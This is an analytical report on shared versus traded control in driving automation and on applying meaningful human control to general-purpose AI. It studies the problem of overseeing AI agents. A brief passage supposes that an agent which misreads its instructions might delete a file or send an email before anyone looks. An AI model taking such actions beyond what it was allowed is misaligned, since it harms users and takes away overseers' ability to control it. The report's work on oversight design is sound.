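De Winter's most striking argument is a calculation about emergency steering. It uses data from *The Effects of Driver Coupling and Automation Impedance on Emergency Steering Interventions* (Bhardwaj, Lu and colleagues, 2020), in which 48 people drove in a simulator at a constant 60 km/h. Pedestrians, deer or other vehicles suddenly moved into the lane about one second ahead, and the automation steered around them. For a third of the participants, the automation steered alone and turning the wheel had no effect. The others could influence the car while the automation guided them either weakly or strongly. The weak guidance had a stiffness of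 about 0.1 newton metres per degree, as in the example above, and the strong guidance was about three times as stiff.

After the automation handled eight obstacles correctly, each participant experienced one fault. The automation either didn't react to an obstacle or steered into oncoming traffic when there was no obstacle.

| Collisions | Automation alone | Strong guidance | Weak guidance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
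| Automation works | 0 of 128 | 6 of 128 | 29 of 128 |
| Automation doesn't react | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Automation steers into traffic | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| De Winter's estimate per 1,000 emergencies | 10 | 55 | 228 |

De Winter supposes that the automation works in 99% of emergencies and steers into traffic in the other 1%. Automation alone would then cause 10 collisions in 1,000 emergencies. With strong guidance, there would be about 46 collisions in the 990 emergencies where the automation works (990 × 6/128) and about 9 in the 10 where it fails (10 × 7/8), or 55 in total. With weak guidance, there would be about 224 and 4, or 228 in total. His arithmetic is correct. He adds that automation alone would still do best if it failed a quarter of the time. That is also correct, but the totals would be 250 for automation alone, 254 with strong guidance and 264 with weak guidance,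 which is practically a tie when each fault rate comes from only eight drivers.

A bigger problem with the calculation is that De Winter's 1% doesn't measure how many false alarms occur for each real emergency. This ratio matters because the trials in which the automation steered into traffic had no obstacle, so they were false alarms, which can happen at any time during ordinary driving. At the collision rates in the table, automation alone remains the best choice until there are about 360 false alarms per 1,000 real emergencies, assuming that it handles all the real ones correctly. Since real emergencies are rare, even a system that seldom misfires could reach that ratio.

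Abbink expected critics to cite emergency systems as a counterexample and argued that these systems do a different job. Nobody keeps their foot on the gas because they trust automatic braking to save them, so the driver never becomes a backup monitor. He is mostly right. Participants in the simulator steered by themselves until an obstacle appeared, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when somebody supervises automation for an hour.

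But Abbink also says that emergency systems act where people can't, and the data don't fit this very well. When the automation didn't react, six of the eight drivers in the weak guidance group (75%) avoided the obstacle without help, compared with 77% when the guidance was working. The fault came last, when the drivers had had some practice, but weak guidance seems to have hardly helped them. This weakens the case for using gentle forces in an emergency. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest guidance that becomes stiffer when the automation's confidence is high and softer when it is low. A car could also combine gentle lane guidance with automatic emergency steering, which Abbink's argument for shared control doesn't rule out.

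### When to share and when to trade

Petermeijer thinks that Abbink and De Winter disagree about which environments automation can handle. De Winter assumes that it can already handle most of them or soon will, while Abbink expects it to struggle for a long time in moderately complex traffic. Petermeijer therefore recommends traded control in simple environments such as motorways, provided that the car can warn the driver early and bring itself to safety. His example is a Mercedes-Benz system that drives on certain stretches of motorway at up to 60 km/h and gives the driver 10 seconds to take over. He recommends shared control where the limits of the automation are unclear and the driver may have to act immediately.

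He also expects that in the most complex environments, such as city centres with mixed traffic, drivers will have to switch off even shared control and drive manually. This is hard to reconcile with his statement that urban driving requires shared control, or traded control with the driver's hands near the wheel. De Winter and colleagues describe the curves behind this proposal as hypothetical, so it is a plausible but untested way to organise the disagreement.

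Petermeijer criticises both sides for leaving out inconvenient facts. He says Abbink ignores that a driver can have both hands on the wheel and their mind elsewhere, and that imperfect automation is a nuisance under both shared and traded control. Petermeijer and colleagues, including Abbink and De Winter, found this second problem on a test track in 2022. They used the same steering algorithm for both kinds of control, and it guided the car uncomfortably close past a parked car. With traded control, drivers took over, which switched the automation off. With shared control, they could correct the car and keep the automation on, but they had to push against it. They preferred shared control. Because the algorithm was identical, this is a fairer comparison than most, but it doesn't show whether shared control reduces crashes.

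Abbink sets a different condition for trading control. He writes that traded control is "the best solution" once automation is reliable enough for carmakers to take responsibility while it is active. But a company might accept liability for a mediocre system because it can afford the claims, or refuse it for an excellent one. With the mediocre system, the driver would be free of blame but might still be in danger, so Petermeijer's question about how much time the driver has would still matter.

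Abbink and De Winter disagree less than the debate format suggests. In the original lectures, each had 20 minutes to make their case, and their students were surprised that two academics could disagree so much. But De Winter had co-written the 2018 paper with Abbink, including its concession that trading control is sometimes better.

### Newer comparisons

Few studies have yet directly compared shared control with automation that a human supervises. *Can Shared Control Improve Overtaking Performance* (2022) did so with a conventional system that steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. Shared control was safer during overtaking, and drivers found it more useful and satisfying.

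In the 2026 simulator experiment by George and colleagues, drivers felt about equally responsible under shared and traded control, but the experiment shows how much depends on the details of traded control. The automation gave up all its authority when the driver applied more than 0.2 newton metres of torque, and regained it only after the torque had stayed below that threshold for more than a second. The 0.75 newton metres in the worked example would have switched it off. Drivers could therefore override the automation with little force under traded control, but they then lost its help. Shared control kept helping them, though they had to keep pushing against it when they disagreed.

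Some carmakers already sell something close to Abbink's design. Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues (2025), in *Design intent gets lost in translation*, studied "cooperative steering", in which lane-centring stays on while the driver steers within the lane. At the time, Ford and Nissan used it, but Tesla and General Motors didn't. Owners of cooperative systems were more willing to steer towards the side of the lane themselves, and more likely to want their hands on the wheel when a large vehicle was next to them. This is only weak support for Abbink's hope that shared control keeps drivers engaged, because people chose which car to buy, and may not drive the way they say they would.

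### Driverless cars in 2026

The evidence on driverless cars has become much stronger since the debate. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group funded by insurers, compared Waymo's driverless taxis with human drivers over roughly 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. The advantage doesn't seem to hold equally everywhere, as Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) singles out Austin as an exception. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, cautions that crash data for driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data for human drivers.

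Waymo's own figures cover more driving. The company calculates that its cars had 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). That implies about 185 such crashes instead of about 1,025. Loupia (2026) adds in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* that the difference is larger for pedestrians and cyclists, but that the result depends on the method. Enrico (2026) reports in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* that crashes in Los Angeles tripled as the fleet grew, while the rate per mile fell and most crashes were minor.

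These figures support De Winter's optimism about the technology. In 2022 Abbink described Waymo as operating in the less congested parts of some major cities and stressed how far the industry was from cars that drive themselves always and everywhere. The industry is still far from that, but a self-driving car can already be safer than a person in the places where it does work. In those places, the safety case for keeping a driver at the wheel is now weak.

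Waymo's safety record doesn't show that traded control is safe in a car whose owner has to supervise it. A driverless taxi never hands control to a distracted passenger at short notice, so its record doesn't show how well people take over. The figures also compare Waymo with ordinary human drivers, not with drivers who share control. For a carmaker that still needs a responsible driver, the evidence for choosing between shared and traded control comes mostly from simulator experiments and a few tests on real roads and tracks.

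## How far the argument applies to general-purpose AI

Abbink has said much less about AI outside vehicles and robots, and most of what he has said concerns recruitment software. In his 2023 interview with TU Delft, he described research on designing such software so that human resources staff understand the basis of its decisions and are "equipped to reject the advice". A person who accepts or rejects advice still acts alone, so this isn't shared control. A short search found no statement by him on chatbots, generative AI or AI agents that carry out long tasks by themselves. His recent work on collaboration, such as *Achieving Meaningful Collaboration* (Mol, Peternel and colleagues, 2025), still concerns physical tasks. Applying his definition to general-purpose AI is therefore this report's analysis, not a claim he makes.

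In *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021), Abbink and twelve co-authors come closest to extending the argument to general-purpose AI. They call shared control "a promising approach" to keeping people's ability to control a system in balance with their authority over it. They also repeat the 2018 definition with "AI agents" in place of "robots", and leave out the condition that person and machine could each do the task alone. This is broader than anything in Abbink's lecture slides. But they use "AI agent" for driving automation too, and the applications they list for shared control are vehicles, surgery, brain-machine interfaces and learning. They don't argue that shared control would work for software that only handles text or data.

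### Four properties of meaningful human control

Most of that paper is about four properties a system should have if people are to keep meaningful control of it. One of its two running examples is a hiring system. Applicants answer set questions on video, and software scores them by relating their facial expressions, choice of words and tone of voice to traits such as creativity. Its developers trained it on interviews with the employer's current staff and on their annual evaluations. The employer chooses a pass mark, and the software lists the applicants who reach the next round. Neither the employer nor the applicants get an explanation of the scores.

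Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want designers to give a system like this an explicit "moral operational design domain", which defines what the system ought to do as well as what it can do. For example, a hammer can injure somebody, but it ought only to drive nails. Carmakers already define the roads, weather and other conditions for which they design their automation. In hiring, the employer may want more applicants and less discrimination, while applicants want a say in how they present themselves, and these aims can conflict. The limits of the domain will therefore stay blurred, and people have to judge when to depart from them. They may also decide not to use AI at all.

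People and AI should also have compatible representations of the task and of each other's abilities. If the employer, the applicants and the software each have a different representation of "creativity", the scores can be consistent and still measure the wrong thing.

The property closest to Abbink's work on driving is that nobody should have more authority than they are able to use, or more responsibility than authority. A manager who has the final say but only signs off the software's recommendations fails this test, much like a driver who has lost track of the road.

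Finally, there should be explicit links between what the AI does and people who know that they are responsible for it. Anyone who makes a morally significant decision about the system should be aware of that responsibility at the time, and it should be easy to trace a bad outcome back to the decisions that led to it. Abbink told TU Delft that in practice the responsibility often lies with whole organisations, because many people handle the software. If they aren't aware of their responsibility, he said, nobody should pretend to the end user that the system is under meaningful control.

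Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues consider all four properties necessary but not sufficient, and each is a matter of degree. None requires a person to act continuously with the machine. In *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, Calvert (2025) describes meaningful human control as explaining how people can control an autonomous system when they aren't operating it. So Abbink's principle that responsibility must match ability applies fairly easily to AI in general, though shared control is only one way of satisfying it.

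In the 2024 handbook introduction, Abbink and colleagues caution against overrating human control, using the example that people can drive drunk but self-driving cars can't. They write that relaxing control doesn't necessarily cause malfunctions or responsibility gaps. They separately warn that AI can be too fast for people to oversee. Human control may be unnecessary for some tasks, while for others it may be desirable but impossible at the system's speed.

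### Four cases

Whether work with general-purpose AI counts as shared control depends on how a person uses it. The table applies the 2018 definition to four cases.

| Case | Arrangement | Where it departs from shared control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A tool ranks job applicants for a recruiter | Decision support | Only the recruiter acts |
| A programmer and an assistant edit the same code together | Closest to shared control | Neither feels what the other is about to do |
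| An agent works for hours between approvals | Traded control, with supervision if the person watches | Person and agent act at different times |
| A person directs a large team of agents | Supervisory control | The person sets goals but can't take part in each agent's work |

The ranking tool is a clear case as long as the recruiter really decides. The hiring system described above is different, because it compiles the list itself and no person considers the applicants below the pass mark. The employer sets a goal and the software works to meet it, which is supervisory control. A company that called such a system "advice" would be hiding that the software makes the final decision about everyone it rejects.

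Whether a programmer and a coding assistant share control depends on how they work together. If the assistant suggests a line and the programmer accepts it, the assistant is giving advice. If they take turns, they are trading control at short intervals. They come close to sharing it when both change the same file at the same time and each responds to the other's edits and to the test results. Either could do the work alone, which meets one condition for shared control, but it is doubtful whether the task is "dynamic" in the control engineering sense. A half-finished program stays as it is until somebody edits it, whereas a car soon leaves the road if nobody steers. Shared control is also less necessary for this reason, since a programmer who has lost track can stop and read the code.

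Abbink's objection to monitoring is weaker for an agent that works for hours. The person who comes back to approve the work lacks an up-to-date picture of it, as Bainbridge's operators did, but can spend an afternoon getting one. Abbink and colleagues accepted trading control in this kind of case, but they assumed that the system could identify every situation that needs a person and report it in time. An agent that has misunderstood its instructions may not detect that it needs a person, and it may delete a file or send an email before anyone looks.

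The 2018 definition allows one operator to share control with several systems, although the paper deals only with one person and one tool or vehicle. Nobody could respond to a team of a hundred agents as each of them acts, so the person overseeing them has to rely on instructions, limits and reports. Calvert describes one suitable approach from the debate on autonomous weapons, "boxed autonomy", in which people set fixed limits on a system in advance. For software agents, that could mean denying them access to payments or to a company's live systems.

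### Feel, speed and ability

A driver and car exchange forces through the steering wheel, and the driver can respond to them by reflex. Even the programmer and the assistant have no such channel. Abbink and colleagues point out that people have to notice and interpret visual feedback before they can act on it, and the same is true of text on a screen. Adding vibration to a keyboard wouldn't help much, because force can't convey an assistant's reasons for reorganising a database. Abbink and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unknown how to convey strategic messages by touch, and that pedals, steering wheels and joysticks will presumably be insufficient.

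Forces also have the advantage of adding up, so if the driver and the automation steer toward different angles, the wheel can settle between them. A choice between deleting a function and keeping it has no such midpoint.

Speed is a bigger problem. A token averages about three-quarters of an English word, so a language model that generates 100 tokens a second writes about 4,500 words a minute. Someone who reads 250 words a minute would need 18 hours to read what it writes in an hour. The automation in a car also calculates much faster than a person can think, but the driver only has to follow the movement of the car. Someone reading an agent's output has nothing similar to follow unless the agent slows down or summarises its work, and a summary can leave out the mistake.

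The third obstacle is the condition that either the human or the machine could do the task alone under ideal circumstances. A programmer who asks for code in a language they don't know doesn't meet it, nor does a patient who asks for an analysis of their own scan. They resemble the pilot of an aircraft that is too unstable to fly without a computer. If "ideal circumstances" could include years of training, the condition would exclude almost nothing. More importantly, a person who can't do the task may not recognise when to resist the machine.

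These obstacles are a problem for Abbink's position because his safety argument would otherwise suit general-purpose AI well. He recommends shared control mainly for conditions that the designers didn't foresee, and the designers of a general-purpose assistant can't foresee most of its uses. Kuilman, Nyholm and colleagues, including Cavalcante Siebert, who also co-wrote the original paper, ran into this problem in *Is Meaningful Human Control Over Personalised AI Assistants Possible?* (2025), when they applied the four properties to assistants that manage a person's affairs. They couldn't find a clear way to define the moral design domain, since it is unclear who should decide how large it is and what duties apply within it.

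### Sharing decisions instead of movements

The best reply on Abbink's behalf is that people can share control of plans and decisions, which move more slowly than text. Abbink and colleagues already allow for this. Their framework divides a task into four levels, here with their driving examples:

- Strategic: choosing a route to the destination.
- Tactical: deciding on a manoeuvre, such as a lane change.
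- Operational: keeping a certain speed or distance.
- Execution: the muscle or motor signals that move the controls.

At each level, the person or the machine can have sole control, or the two can trade or share it. For example, they might share the tactical decision to merge while the machine steers. When a person hands a goal down to a machine, Abbink and colleagues classify this as trading control between levels.

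The brain-controlled wheelchair shows how a person and a machine can share a decision without a steering wheel. The user imagines a movement, electrodes on the scalp pick up the brain activity, and a computer estimates what the user wants. These signals are slow and unreliable, so the computer also uses information about the chair's surroundings to interpret them. Abbink and colleagues list several ways to combine the signals with this information, including weighted sums and probabilistic reasoning.

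Suppose, with invented numbers, that the brain signal gives a 60% chance that the user wants to turn left and a 40% chance that they want to turn right. The chair's sensors detect a wall on the left, so its estimate from the surroundings alone is 10% for left and 90% for right. Multiplying the estimates gives 0.06 for left and 0.36 for right, or 14% and 86% after rescaling, so the chair should propose a right turn. This proposal uses both sources without averaging the two directions. If the user thinks it is wrong, their brain may produce a recognisable error signal, which the chair can use to correct itself.

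Similarly, an agent and a programmer could decide together what to build and which approach to take, and the agent would then write the code. This avoids much of the speed problem, because a project may involve only a few dozen important decisions. It also requires less skill from the programmer, since people can often judge a plan they couldn't carry out.

However, to keep sharing control at the tactical level, the person and the agent would both need to be able to revise the plan throughout the work. If the person approves a list of steps and then leaves, they have shared one decision and traded control of the rest of the task. The agent would have to announce each important choice early enough for the person to change it, as the wheelchair does, and indicate when it was near the limits of its competence. It would also have to recognise which choices are important, since a small technical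 decision, such as how long to keep customers' data, can have legal consequences.

An AI assistant that constantly asked its user to share decisions could also lose much of its value, even if every decision improved slightly. Kuilman and colleagues compare AI assistants with human ones and note that a good assistant takes worries away, while a bad one creates work because the employer has to micromanage them.

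This makes it important to choose the right measure of success. In their discussion of brain-controlled devices, Abbink and colleagues warn that full automation will often score best when researchers measure speed and efficiency, especially on trivial tasks. They want evaluations to also consider whether users can do what they want when they want, and how frustrated they are. That is reasonable for a wheelchair, whose purpose is to give its user independence. It is less convincing for a tax return, which most people would gladly hand over entirely, provided that it is done correctly.

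### Checking finished work

Another option is to let the AI work alone, then check the result. Computer-checked proofs are the clearest example. An AI writes a proof in a formal language, and a program such as Lean verifies every step. A mathematician doesn't have to follow the search for the proof or be able to find it themselves, but they must check that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem. The statement is usually far shorter than the proof.

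This arrangement avoids Abbink's objection to the backup monitor, because nobody has to stay alert while the AI works or step in within seconds. The AI's speed doesn't matter either, because the checker is also a machine. For tasks of this kind, shared control would probably add little or nothing to safety, although a mathematician might still want to take part to understand the proof.

Few tasks have results that people can check completely afterwards. Software tests cover only what somebody thought of testing, so a program can pass all of them and still leak personal data. Hiring has no formal definition of who deserves the job. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues argue that an employer who received the assessments only after the selection was over would have no control over the hiring system. Checking afterwards also comes too late for actions that people can't undo, such as sending a confidential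 document to the wrong person. An agent could prepare such actions and wait for approval, but then the outcome again depends on how well a person judges them.

### What official oversight requires

Recent official statements mostly address that quality. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights calls for responsibility to rest with those best able to prevent harm. It finds that large technology companies are too free to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. This is close to Abbink's complaint about carmakers and drivers, though the committee discusses companies and public bodies more than individual users.

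The committee writes that, for automated decisions, the "mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough". Crick (2026) explains in *Human rights in the loop* that the committee wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to reach their own objective view. Crick, a scientific adviser to the UK government writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers also need permission and enough time to act on that view. He cites a 2022 review of 41 policies that prescribe human oversight, in which Green argued that many of the policies assume people can do things that the evidence suggests they can't do reliably.

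The committee's recommendations aren't law, but the European Union has binding rules for high-risk AI. According to Crick's summary, Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers overseers' awareness of a system's limitations and of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Where appropriate, overseers must also be able to disregard, override or stop the system. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that, under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a company can't avoid the high-risk category by adding a human reviewer. Under a delay that EU negotiators had provisionally agreed, the duties would apply to recruitment systems from 2 December 2027, according to another law firm, Osborne Clarke.

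None of these requirements amounts to shared control, and the committee's demand for independence conflicts with it. In shared control, the machine is supposed to influence a person's actions as they happen. But a recruiter judging whether software treated an applicant fairly should form an opinion before the software can influence it.
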